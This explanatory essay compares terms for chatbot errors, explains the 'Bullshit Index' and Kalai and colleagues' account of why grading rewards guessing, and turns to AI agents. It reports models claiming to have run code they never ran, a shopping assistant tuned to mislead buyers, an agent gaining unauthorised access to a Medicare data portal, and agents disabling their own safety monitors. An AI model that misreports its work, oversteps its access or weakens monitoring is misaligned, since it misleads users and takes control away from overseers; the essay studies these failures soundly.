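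Hicks, Humphries and Slater object that "confabulation" wrongly implies that something exceptional happens when an answer is false. The objection is fair about how people might hear the word, but less convincing about how memory works. Human recollection is partly reconstruction even when it is accurate, as de Boer and colleagues explain, so true and false memories also have much in common.

"Confabulation" leaves out some errors. If a model repeats a mistake from its training text, de Boer and colleagues call the model misinformed and don't count the answer as a confabulation. The word's meaning isn't settled either. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues use it in a narrower, statistical sense for arbitrary wrong answers that can change when a model answers the same question again. The word also does little to answer the objection about stigma, because confabulation, like hallucination, is a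 symptom.

### Misinformation and fabrication

Hatem and colleagues had first proposed "AI confabulations" in a letter to a medical journal. Teva Brender, the doctor they were writing to, agreed about dropping "hallucinations" but replied that "confabulations" also made the software sound alive. Hatem's group then settled on "AI misinformation", which people who know nothing about AI can understand. ChatGPT also suggested "misinformation" when they asked it for an accurate word, but its answer is hardly independent evidence.

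"Misinformation" describes the result without specifying the cause. It may lead people to blame bad data, but Kalai and colleagues proved that even error-free training text should produce some false answers. Hatem and colleagues' claim that models are only as accurate as the information they receive is therefore too simple.

*The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, a United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala, suggests "data-driven fabrication" to direct attention to the data and the model's design. "Fabrication" suits an invented court case or reference, because readers who hear the word will know to check whether the case or reference exists. It fits less well when an error rearranges real material, as in the summary about Khan. It can also imply dishonesty, as in "fabricating evidence", which brings back the human motive that Marwala wants to remove.

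### Speech without concern for truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued for the word "bullshit", which they took from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt contrasted bullshit with lying. A liar cares what the truth is because they want to lead someone away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true, like a student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound as if they have. The bullshitter's statement may even be true, but in a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, Frankfurt writes, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise."

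Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit because some of Frankfurt's examples don't involve deceiving people about what the speaker is up to. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to deceive people in this way. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth, and if it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing text. Unlike a rock, which also doesn't intend to tell the truth, ChatGPT produces sentences that look like statements of fact.

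They are more cautious about hard bullshit. They argue that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, and that one might treat this function as an intention to pass for an ordinary partner in conversation. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reply that a program doesn't have intentions just because we can describe it as if it did. They also find no evidence that the developers built ChatGPT to deceive people about its purpose.

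Hicks and colleagues' most important claim for trust is that ChatGPT's true statements are bullshit too, because they come from the same process as the false ones. They conclude that people should be wary of relying on any of its output. This corrects the impression that errors are occasional lapses, but it doesn't help users tell a good answer from a bad one. Hicks and colleagues accept that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance, but the word "bullshit" doesn't indicate how much more.

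In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) denies that the model is indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense, because Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards truth in pursuit of some other motive and chatbots have no such motive. Actors rehearsing a script don't care whether their lines are true, but nobody accuses them of bullshitting. He compares a chatbot to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field yet helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true.

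Comparing a language model to a compass explains its reliability better than appealing to motive or indifference. A compass works well in most places but badly near the magnetic poles, and a traveller needs to know where it fails. Wyatt, in *Output first*, also sets aside the speaker's attitude and would judge bullshit by the quality of the output. A correct and useful answer would then not be bullshit, whatever produced it. This makes the word easier to apply, but it loses Frankfurt's insight that a person who says something true might have said it even if it were false.

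### Measuring indifference

That insight can be tested by comparing what a model says with its own estimate of the truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, define a "Bullshit Index" for this purpose. For each statement they obtain a probability p that the model assigns to its being true, which they call its internal belief. They read p from the model's first token when it answers a multiple-choice question. They also record the claim y that the model makes to the user, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is

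BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, q is the share of "true" claims, and r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and one near 1 means that they are almost unrelated.

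Suppose three shopping assistants have the same beliefs about a television and make different claims about it. The figures are invented.

| Feature | Belief that the television has it | Honest assistant | Eager assistant | Lying assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3D films | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4K picture | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 240 Hz screen | 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
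| Correlation r | | 0.99 | 0.65 | −0.99 |
| Index | | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

For the eager assistant, μ₁ is 0.633, μ₀ is 0.1, σ is 0.354 and q is 0.75. This gives r = 0.533/0.354 × 0.433, or about 0.65, and an index of 0.35. The liar scores as low as the honest assistant because its claims depend just as closely on its beliefs, but in reverse. A low index therefore does not prove honesty unless r is positive. It does not show that the beliefs are correct either, because an assistant that sincerely repeats its own mistakes also scores near 0.

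Liang and colleagues applied the index in a simulated shop where the user saw only prices and the assistant could see product information. They set up three versions of each situation. In one, the cheapest item had the feature the user wanted; in another, it lacked the feature; and in the third, the assistant had no information about the feature. They compared two small Llama models before and after training on ratings of users' immediate satisfaction.

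The index rose by 0.285 after the training. The table shows how often the larger model (8 billion parameters) claimed that the item had the feature.

| What the assistant could see | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The item had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The test used equal numbers of the three situations, so these figures also show how often the assistant's claims were supported. When it said that the item had the feature, its information supported this about 73% of the time before training but only about 39% afterwards. When it said that the item lacked the feature, its information supported this about 75% of the time before training and 79% afterwards, so a shopper could trust a "no" as much as before. Calling the assistant "indifferent to truth" leaves out the useful fact that its errors tended to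 favour the sale.

These results are a problem for the view that predicting the next token is enough to make a model indifferent. The models predicted tokens both before and after the training, but their claims followed their information much more closely before the training. Hicks and colleagues could reply that following information is not the same as caring about it. That is true, but their claim about indifference is then compatible with any value of the index and can't help a user decide what to believe.

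Ratings don't always have so large an effect. Liang and colleagues trained their models for satisfaction when the advice was given, before the buyer could find out whether the product was good. The models were also small and are now old. The index depends on how well the first token's probability represents a belief, which is doubtful because post-training can itself distort such probabilities.

The formula also gives no value when an assistant answers "yes" to everything, the most extreme case of ignoring one's beliefs, because there are no "no" claims from which to calculate μ₀. A similar problem affects the scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a second test. Those scenarios all included negative information about the product, so an honest assistant's beliefs and claims would hardly vary, leaving little to correlate. The paper also reports correlations of −0.48 and −0.13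 for these models, which would give scores of 0.52 and 0.87 instead. The paper's results for the shop are much stronger evidence.

Liang and colleagues also counted instances of misleading language, including paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. An adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk is paltering. After the training, paltering became more common, and the loss to buyers associated with it nearly doubled. A test for false sentences alone would miss it. "Bullshit" covers this case well, unlike "hallucination" and "fabrication". But people find bullshit hard to identify consistently. In the studies that Liang and colleagues ran to check their automatic judge, agreement between human raters was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

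### Plain words or the familiar one

Pantsar and Fabry want to end the search for a better metaphor drawn from the human mind. They say a metaphor can fail in three ways: the two things may be too different, there may be no workable way to match their parts, or the familiar thing may itself be unclear. "Snakes are just big worms" fails in the first way, because it leaves out that some snakes can kill.

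Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" fails in all three respects. Chatbots have no conscious experiences, producing language is an action whereas hallucination is perceptual, and researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are. "Confabulation", they say, is just as hard to define, and a chatbot has no personal memories to get wrong. "Bullshit" implies that the chatbot has an agenda. They recommend plainer words such as "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or "wrong".

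Their worry about treating software as a person is reasonable, especially when people ask chatbots for advice on emotional matters. However, their standard for metaphors seems too strict. Voltage is very different from water pressure, yet comparing them leads to correct predictions about current. A computer virus isn't alive, but the name helps people understand that it can spread. For trust, the important question is whether the expectations a word creates are correct. By that test, "confabulation" does fairly well on obscure facts, even though chatbots have no personal past to misremember.

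The word "wrong" isn't misleading, but it doesn't distinguish a slip in arithmetic from an outdated address or an invented court case, which a user would need to check in different ways. Someone who knows that a chatbot is sometimes wrong may expect the mistakes a careful person makes, and not think to check whether a court case exists.

Smith and colleagues want to replace "hallucination", but they list two points in its favour: people commonly understand it, and it conveys that the model creates something. They concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less evocative. Familiarity matters because a warning is of little use if the people who need it have to look up the word. Researchers also have reason to keep "hallucination" because hundreds of papers already use it for unsupported output, however inconsistently. A new word would make those papers harder to find and would not settle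 the disagreements about what to count.

According to Pantsar and Fabry, OpenAI kept the word "hallucination" in its report on GPT-4 but acknowledged in a footnote that the term could suggest human qualities and give people wrong ideas about how the model learns. They suspect that a company might prefer the word because it hides a weakness in the product. That is speculation about motives, and researchers had used the term for years before ChatGPT had customers.

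### Cause, blame and remedy

The words also differ in whom they seem to accuse and what they suggest doing about it.

| Word | Suggested cause | Who seems to be at fault | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A lapse in perception | The model | Put it in touch with real sources |
| Confabulation | A gap in memory | Nobody, since there is no intent to deceive | Supply the missing facts or have someone check |
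| Misinformation | Bad information | Whoever supplied or spread it | Better data and fact-checking |
| Fabrication | Invention in place of facts | The developers, or a dishonest machine | Check that the thing exists |
| Bullshit | A process that doesn't aim at truth | Those who build and use it | Distrust all output, or change what training rewards |
| Error | None in particular | Nobody in particular | Depends on the error |

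The hallucination metaphor is misleading, but it can still suggest a useful remedy. Hicks and colleagues argued that it encouraged people to connect chatbots to real sources, and that such attempts had failed. They were right that a model can misuse a database, but the FreshQA results showed that it can benefit from a relevant document in its context without perceiving the world.

Smith and colleagues recommend human oversight because they see the models' errors as confabulation. They compare language models to the brain's left hemisphere when damage to the right leaves it unchecked, and suggest that a person can supply the missing judgement. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the neurology, and it works only if the person can recognise the error. Liang and colleagues propose a remedy that follows more directly from their diagnosis. People would rate an answer after seeing a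 simulation of what happened next, such as the buyer discovering that the television lacked the feature, instead of rating it on first impressions. They report that this drastically reduced the problem.

Marwala argues that "hallucination" lets companies avoid blame by making a predictable fault look like a quirk of the machine. Hicks and colleagues also warn in Scientific American that attributing agency to a program can shift responsibility away from its programmers and users. That is a good argument for calling ChatGPT a bullshit machine, but it is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that ChatGPT may itself intend to mislead, which would give it the agency they want to deny.

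A deployer's instructions can matter as much as the model. In one test by Liang and colleagues, the prompt cast GPT-4o-mini as a salesperson for a used red car with a misfiring engine. Its reply praised the colour, mentioned the misfires as a possible "easy fix", and recommended the car to anyone who needed "a reliable ride". Across several models, prompts that asked the assistant to serve a company's interests as well as the user's increased every kind of misleading language the researchers measured. A buyer who was told that the assistant had hallucinated would have no reason to ask who had given it instructions to sell the car.

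## Why models guess, and what OpenAI's 2025 explanation shows

"Stochastic parrot" and "hallucination" each hint at a cause of false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* tries to derive the cause mathematically. Adam Kalai, two OpenAI colleagues and a Georgia Tech researcher argue that pretraining gives a model a tendency to state plausible falsehoods, and that later training fails to remove it because the tests on which developers compete reward guessing. In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

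### Recognising a true statement and producing one

The proof starts from a task that is easier than writing, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are random plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this quiz because it gives every statement a probability. It marks a statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The theorem connects its mistakes in the quiz with its mistakes in writing:

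err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_quiz is the share of quiz questions it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model produces the statements it rates above the cut-off and how often the training text contains them.

A model can get a quiz question wrong in two ways. It may mark a falsehood as valid because it gives the falsehood a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, and it will then write that falsehood at least that often. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, which explains the factor of 2. The model may also mark a true statement as false because its probability is below the cut-off. A well-calibrated model still gives the statements below the cut-off, as a group, the share of probability they have in the text. Little of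 that share can go to the true statements, because they are few and each has a low probability, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, one date is true and 364 are false, ignoring 29 February. With no information about the date, the model gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it marks every date as false. It gets the false half of the quiz right and the true half wrong, for an error rate of ½. With δ at zero, the theorem implies that at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the model's output is false. The actual error rate of a model that picks a date at random is 364/365, also 99.7%.

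A badly calibrated model can avoid the errors the theorem predicts. One that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, but it predicts ordinary text very badly, and pretraining would quickly change it. Calibration in the theorem's sense compares the model's output with the training text, while the kind that matters to users compares confidence with accuracy. A chatbot that refuses to guess birthdays may be badly calibrated in the first sense and perfectly calibrated in the second.

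### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the theorem leads to a prediction of how often a base model will be wrong, based on Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance of seeing something new. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays don't appear there at all. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for such people just as often, and nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong.

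Kalai and colleagues therefore expect base models to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays in this case. The exact theorem subtracts an allowance for chance, which is larger when there are fewer birthday statements. For a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million statements, but only about 8% with one million. Capitals of countries appear often in the training text, so models rarely get them wrong.

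The bound applies only to facts that nothing else in the text helps to predict, and models make other kinds of mistake. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. More facts would not have fixed this error, but a better method did. Getting the birthday right requires the fact itself, which a better method can't supply.

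### How ordinary grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses a birthday at random therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point it would not get by abstaining. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model mark each reply out of 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with factual errors.

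OpenAI's summary of the paper compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report the first three rows below, and the last can be calculated from them.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |

A leaderboard that shows only accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many false answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions and got 22% of the whole test right. If o4-mini had answered a random 48%, it would have got only about 12% of the test right. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only a rough measure of how well GPT-5-thinking-mini chose which questions to answer.

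### The proposed scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold t, give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining if the expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. The model therefore gains by answering exactly when p, its chance of being right, is above the threshold t.

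For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would lower the threshold to 67%.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

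With this penalty, GPT-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA results would come to −56 points per 100 questions and o4-mini's to −201. A program that always replied "I don't know" would beat them both. But the questions didn't mention a penalty, so the models had no basis for answering fewer of them. School examinations have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question and building it into the tests that developers already care about, instead of adding another specialised test for hallucination.

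Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper for *Nature*, tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce errors, they had each model answer a question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions with ordinary grading, this method reduced wrong answers but also right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the method raised every model's score at every penalty. It also raised scores when there was no penalty, but in that case the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

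The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but without the double-checking they still answered far too often, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Even random abstention would have improved their scores at those penalties, so the gains from double-checking there are poor evidence for the method itself. Changing the scoring rules evidently isn't enough if a model can't judge well how likely it is to be right.

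Developers can also train models to follow a stated confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes one method for this. It reports that an earlier attempt failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds, so its method has the model learn when to answer and when to abstain at each threshold.

### What a model's uncertainty reveals

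The scoring rule can only work if a model has some information about when it is likely to be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found such information in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tends to decline questions about a person or thing by default. A familiar subject activates features that suppress this tendency, and the model then answers.

IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test in which the model declined to answer a question about an invented person called Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the signal for a familiar name, the model made up an answer. The signal therefore helps determine whether the model answers.

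VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that a model can give a false answer when it recognises a subject but lacks the specific fact. A likely case would be a scientist whose name appears on hundreds of papers but whose birthday appears on none. This could still be consistent with the finding that models fabricate more about rare concepts, if they are most likely to fabricate rare details about subjects that look familiar.

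Researchers can also estimate uncertainty from outside by asking a question several times. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed a measure for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method groups answers that mean the same thing and then measures how widely the groups are spread:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. The result is 0 if all the answers have the same meaning, and it increases as their meanings vary more. Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In the invented examples below, a model answers each question ten times, in different words each time.

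| Ten answers | Entropy of the wordings | Entropy of the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Nine say Canberra, one says Sydney | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| Ten different birthdays | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| All ten say Sydney | 3.32 | 0 |

The three cases look identical until the grouping makes the birthdays stand out as guesses, which gives a user good reason to look them up. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday would also have shown that it was guessing. But as the last row shows, the measure can miss a common mistake that a model has learned, because the model may repeat it every time and the consistency makes the wrong answer look safe.

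Stated confidence and token probabilities have the same limitation. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studied models that answer using retrieved documents, found that accuracy tended to rise with confidence, but that the models were substantially overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.318. Many of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, so a user who checked only low-confidence answers would catch some errors but miss all of these. The study also looked for the opposite fault, abstaining on questions the model usually gets right, and proposes training against both.

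A model's confidence rises with its accuracy, and it can choose which questions to answer better than at random. This evidence rules out a literal reading of Bender's remark at Harvey Mudd that answers are right "just by chance". Even when the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model can decline to answer, and the evidence suggests that it often has enough information to do so.

### What a 50% "hallucination rate" means

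Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a test called AA-Omniscience that does penalise guessing. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the same reason as Kalai and colleagues, that models and the laboratories training them have an incentive to attempt every question if wrong answers aren't penalised. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private, open-answer questions, and models may not use search or other tools.

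Reported hallucination rates for leading models varied widely in autumn 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

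It would be natural to conclude that half of what Claude Opus 5.5 says is false. But the rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + declined)

Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share on which it guessed instead of declining to answer. The next table converts this share into more familiar measures.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
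|---|---|---|---|
| Published hallucination rate | 4% | 11% | 50% |
| Right, of all questions | 48% | 58% | about 65% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 2% | 5% | about 17% |
| Declined | 50% | 37% | about 17% |
| Wrong, of the answers given | 4% | 7% | about 21% |

Carbon answered about 5% of all the questions wrongly, which is 11% of the 42% that it did not get right. The figures for Opus are estimates from its overall score of 48, assuming that the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. This rule fits the published scores of both Gemini models to within rounding. On this estimate, about one answer in five from Opus was false, but the questions were hard and the model had to answer them from memory. It would do much better with a search engine or easier questions.

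The measure helps show how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but it can rise while a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. A later version correctly answers 30 of the questions the first one declined, but still gets the same 10 wrong. Its rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50%, although it gives no more false answers than before and a smaller share of its answers are false. So the increase from GPT-6 Astra's 50% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't by itself show that the newer model misleads people more often.

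A model that knows very little can also have a very low rate. In a September list, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranked a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with a rate of 1%, presumably because it declined nearly every question. Someone who wants a quick answer to check later may prefer Opus, which got more answers right, while someone who has no way to check might be better off with Argon, which declined half the questions but rarely gave a false answer.

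Rates can also fall without a loss of knowledge. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had dropped from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose modestly. This drop is hard to explain if false answers are an unchangeable property of language models. It fits the view that guessing is partly a behavior that training can alter, although the report doesn't identify what OpenAI changed.

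The incentive has shifted only a little. Artificial Analysis (2026) now includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a widely watched ranking. Accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for 5%. Much of the rest of the index still consists of pass-or-fail tasks.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Better scoring could still help, even though several researchers have claimed to prove that language models will always hallucinate. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli gave one such proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They represent the truth as a function that assigns the right output to every input, and count any difference between this and a model's output as a hallucination. No single model can match every such function on every input. But under this definition, a model also hallucinates if it replies "I don't know" where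 the function gives an answer. The proof doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong about the things people ask.

An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), introduced the bound based on facts that appear once. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the proof's framework has no notion of truth apart from the documents. Under this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. Correctly adding "Cardiff" to the chameleon story could count as a hallucination for the same reason.

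Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. A model can give the same reply to questions that no computer could answer in a reasonable time, such as a request to decode a securely encrypted message without the key. The program is too limited to be a useful chatbot, but it shows that the proofs of inevitability hold only if the model must always answer or must imitate its training text.

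*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) still maintains that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which bad incentives then increase. For a useful general chatbot, this is probably right in practice. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. Raising the confidence threshold for answering reduces errors, but the model also answers fewer questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model that answers only when it is more than 75% confident could be wrong on nearly a quarter of those answers. At a 90% threshold, the limit falls to a tenth, but the model says "I don't know" more often. Similarly, Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon but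 also got more wrong.

### Objections to the incentive explanation

A model may invent a fact because it doesn't have the right one, or because training has rewarded it for always answering. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them experimentally, which is the most important gap in their paper. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points this out and proposes to separate the causes by comparing questions about real but obscure works with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply differs. If the model's behaviour changes with the incentive while its knowledge stays the same, the incentive must be part of the cause. The study presents this as a complement to the OpenAI paper, whose argument about grading is mathematical.

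That argument proves that guessing maximises a score, but not that leaderboards are the main reason chatbots guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini and abstained on half the questions, so a company can accept a lower score. Developers also decide what to reward in training, and people who rate answers may prefer a confident one whatever a leaderboard shows. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant was trained on ratings of users' satisfaction, not test scores, and it learned to claim features that it had no information about.

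Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. It supplies many missing facts, but when it finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards guessing over abstaining.

A wrong expansion of an acronym does the user little harm, while a wrong load limit for a lift could kill someone, and Kalai and colleagues accept that no single penalty suits both. Their scheme also recognises only "right", "wrong" and "I don't know", so a biography with 30 true statements and one false date counts as an error. Refusing to write it would deprive the reader of everything that was right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that the chatbot give the whole answer and highlight the claims to which it assigns low confidence. A reader could then check the date and leave the rest, but a false claim assigned high confidence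 would not be highlighted.

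## AI agents that misreport or overstep: failures that neither phrase describes

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands, such as opening a web page or changing a file. An agent can do damage before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot's false sentence does no harm until somebody believes it. People also often learn what an agent did from its own report.

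### Code that never ran

In 2025, the research lab Transluce found false reports of this kind even from a model that could not act. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-release o3 Model* describes its tests of an early version of OpenAI's o3. This version had no tool for running code, yet it described running programs, in one case on a 2021 MacBook Pro. When a user asked for a large random prime number, it gave one and wrote that it had tested it. After the user objected that the number wasn't prime, it wrote that it had miscopied the result. Transluce set out to provoke such behaviour, so these conversations don't show how common it was in ordinary use.

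The invented test matters more than the wrong number. Only about one in 345 numbers with 150 digits is prime, or about one in 140 of those that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A large number that a model makes up is therefore almost certainly not prime, and the user's only reason to believe otherwise is the report that a program has checked it.

The parrot description fits this case well. The training text must contain many programmers saying they ran something on their laptop, and a system that repeats how people talk would say so too, even if it had no laptop. A reader who expected "hallucinations" would probably have checked the answer for invented facts, and might have found the account of the test reassuring.

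Researchers could still call the account a hallucination if they treated the record of what the software did as the source. *OpenAI's o3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, takes roughly this view and describes such outputs as hallucinations "in action space". It says they may be easier to verify than other kinds because the system can confirm what happened. That helps whoever runs the system, but a user who sees only the chat doesn't have the record.

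Calling this behaviour "hallucination" doesn't identify its cause or how to fix it. Transluce suggested several possible causes. Training may have rewarded correct final answers whether or not the model described its method truthfully. The model may also have learned to solve problems with a code tool that was missing during the test. Or it may have produced plausible methods because the software removed its earlier reasoning from the context after each reply, leaving it no record to consult when a user asked how it had got a number. That would resemble confabulation. Depending on the cause, a developer would reward honest reports, tell the model which tools it has, or keep its reasoning in the context.

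### The Medicare data portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information.

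The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days after that. The email went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff checked it the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

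Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "unacceptable" (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). He ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the police. Information Age reports that the incident has also strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026).

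OpenAI's explanation dealt mostly with the delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed report, and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had discovered the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity". That phrase means that the agent acted contrary to what people intended, but it doesn't identify the cause.

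The agent's spending figures may all have been correct, so it could have scored perfectly on a hallucination test that counted false statements. The fault lay in how it got them. When the health agency's data proved unavailable, the agent looked for another source, which is what a researcher would want if the source were public. Someone who believed the parrot description might have expected it to invent plausible figures instead. None of this shows that the agent intended anything in Bender and Koller's sense, but the belief that it "only strings words together" would have been a poor reason to leave it unsupervised.

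Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold told Coker that if one of the best-resourced laboratories couldn't see its own agent doing this in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either unless they specifically monitor what their agents do.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Monitoring can fail too. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing internal coding work had weakened the systems meant to catch their misbehaviour. According to the Korea Times article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the models were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

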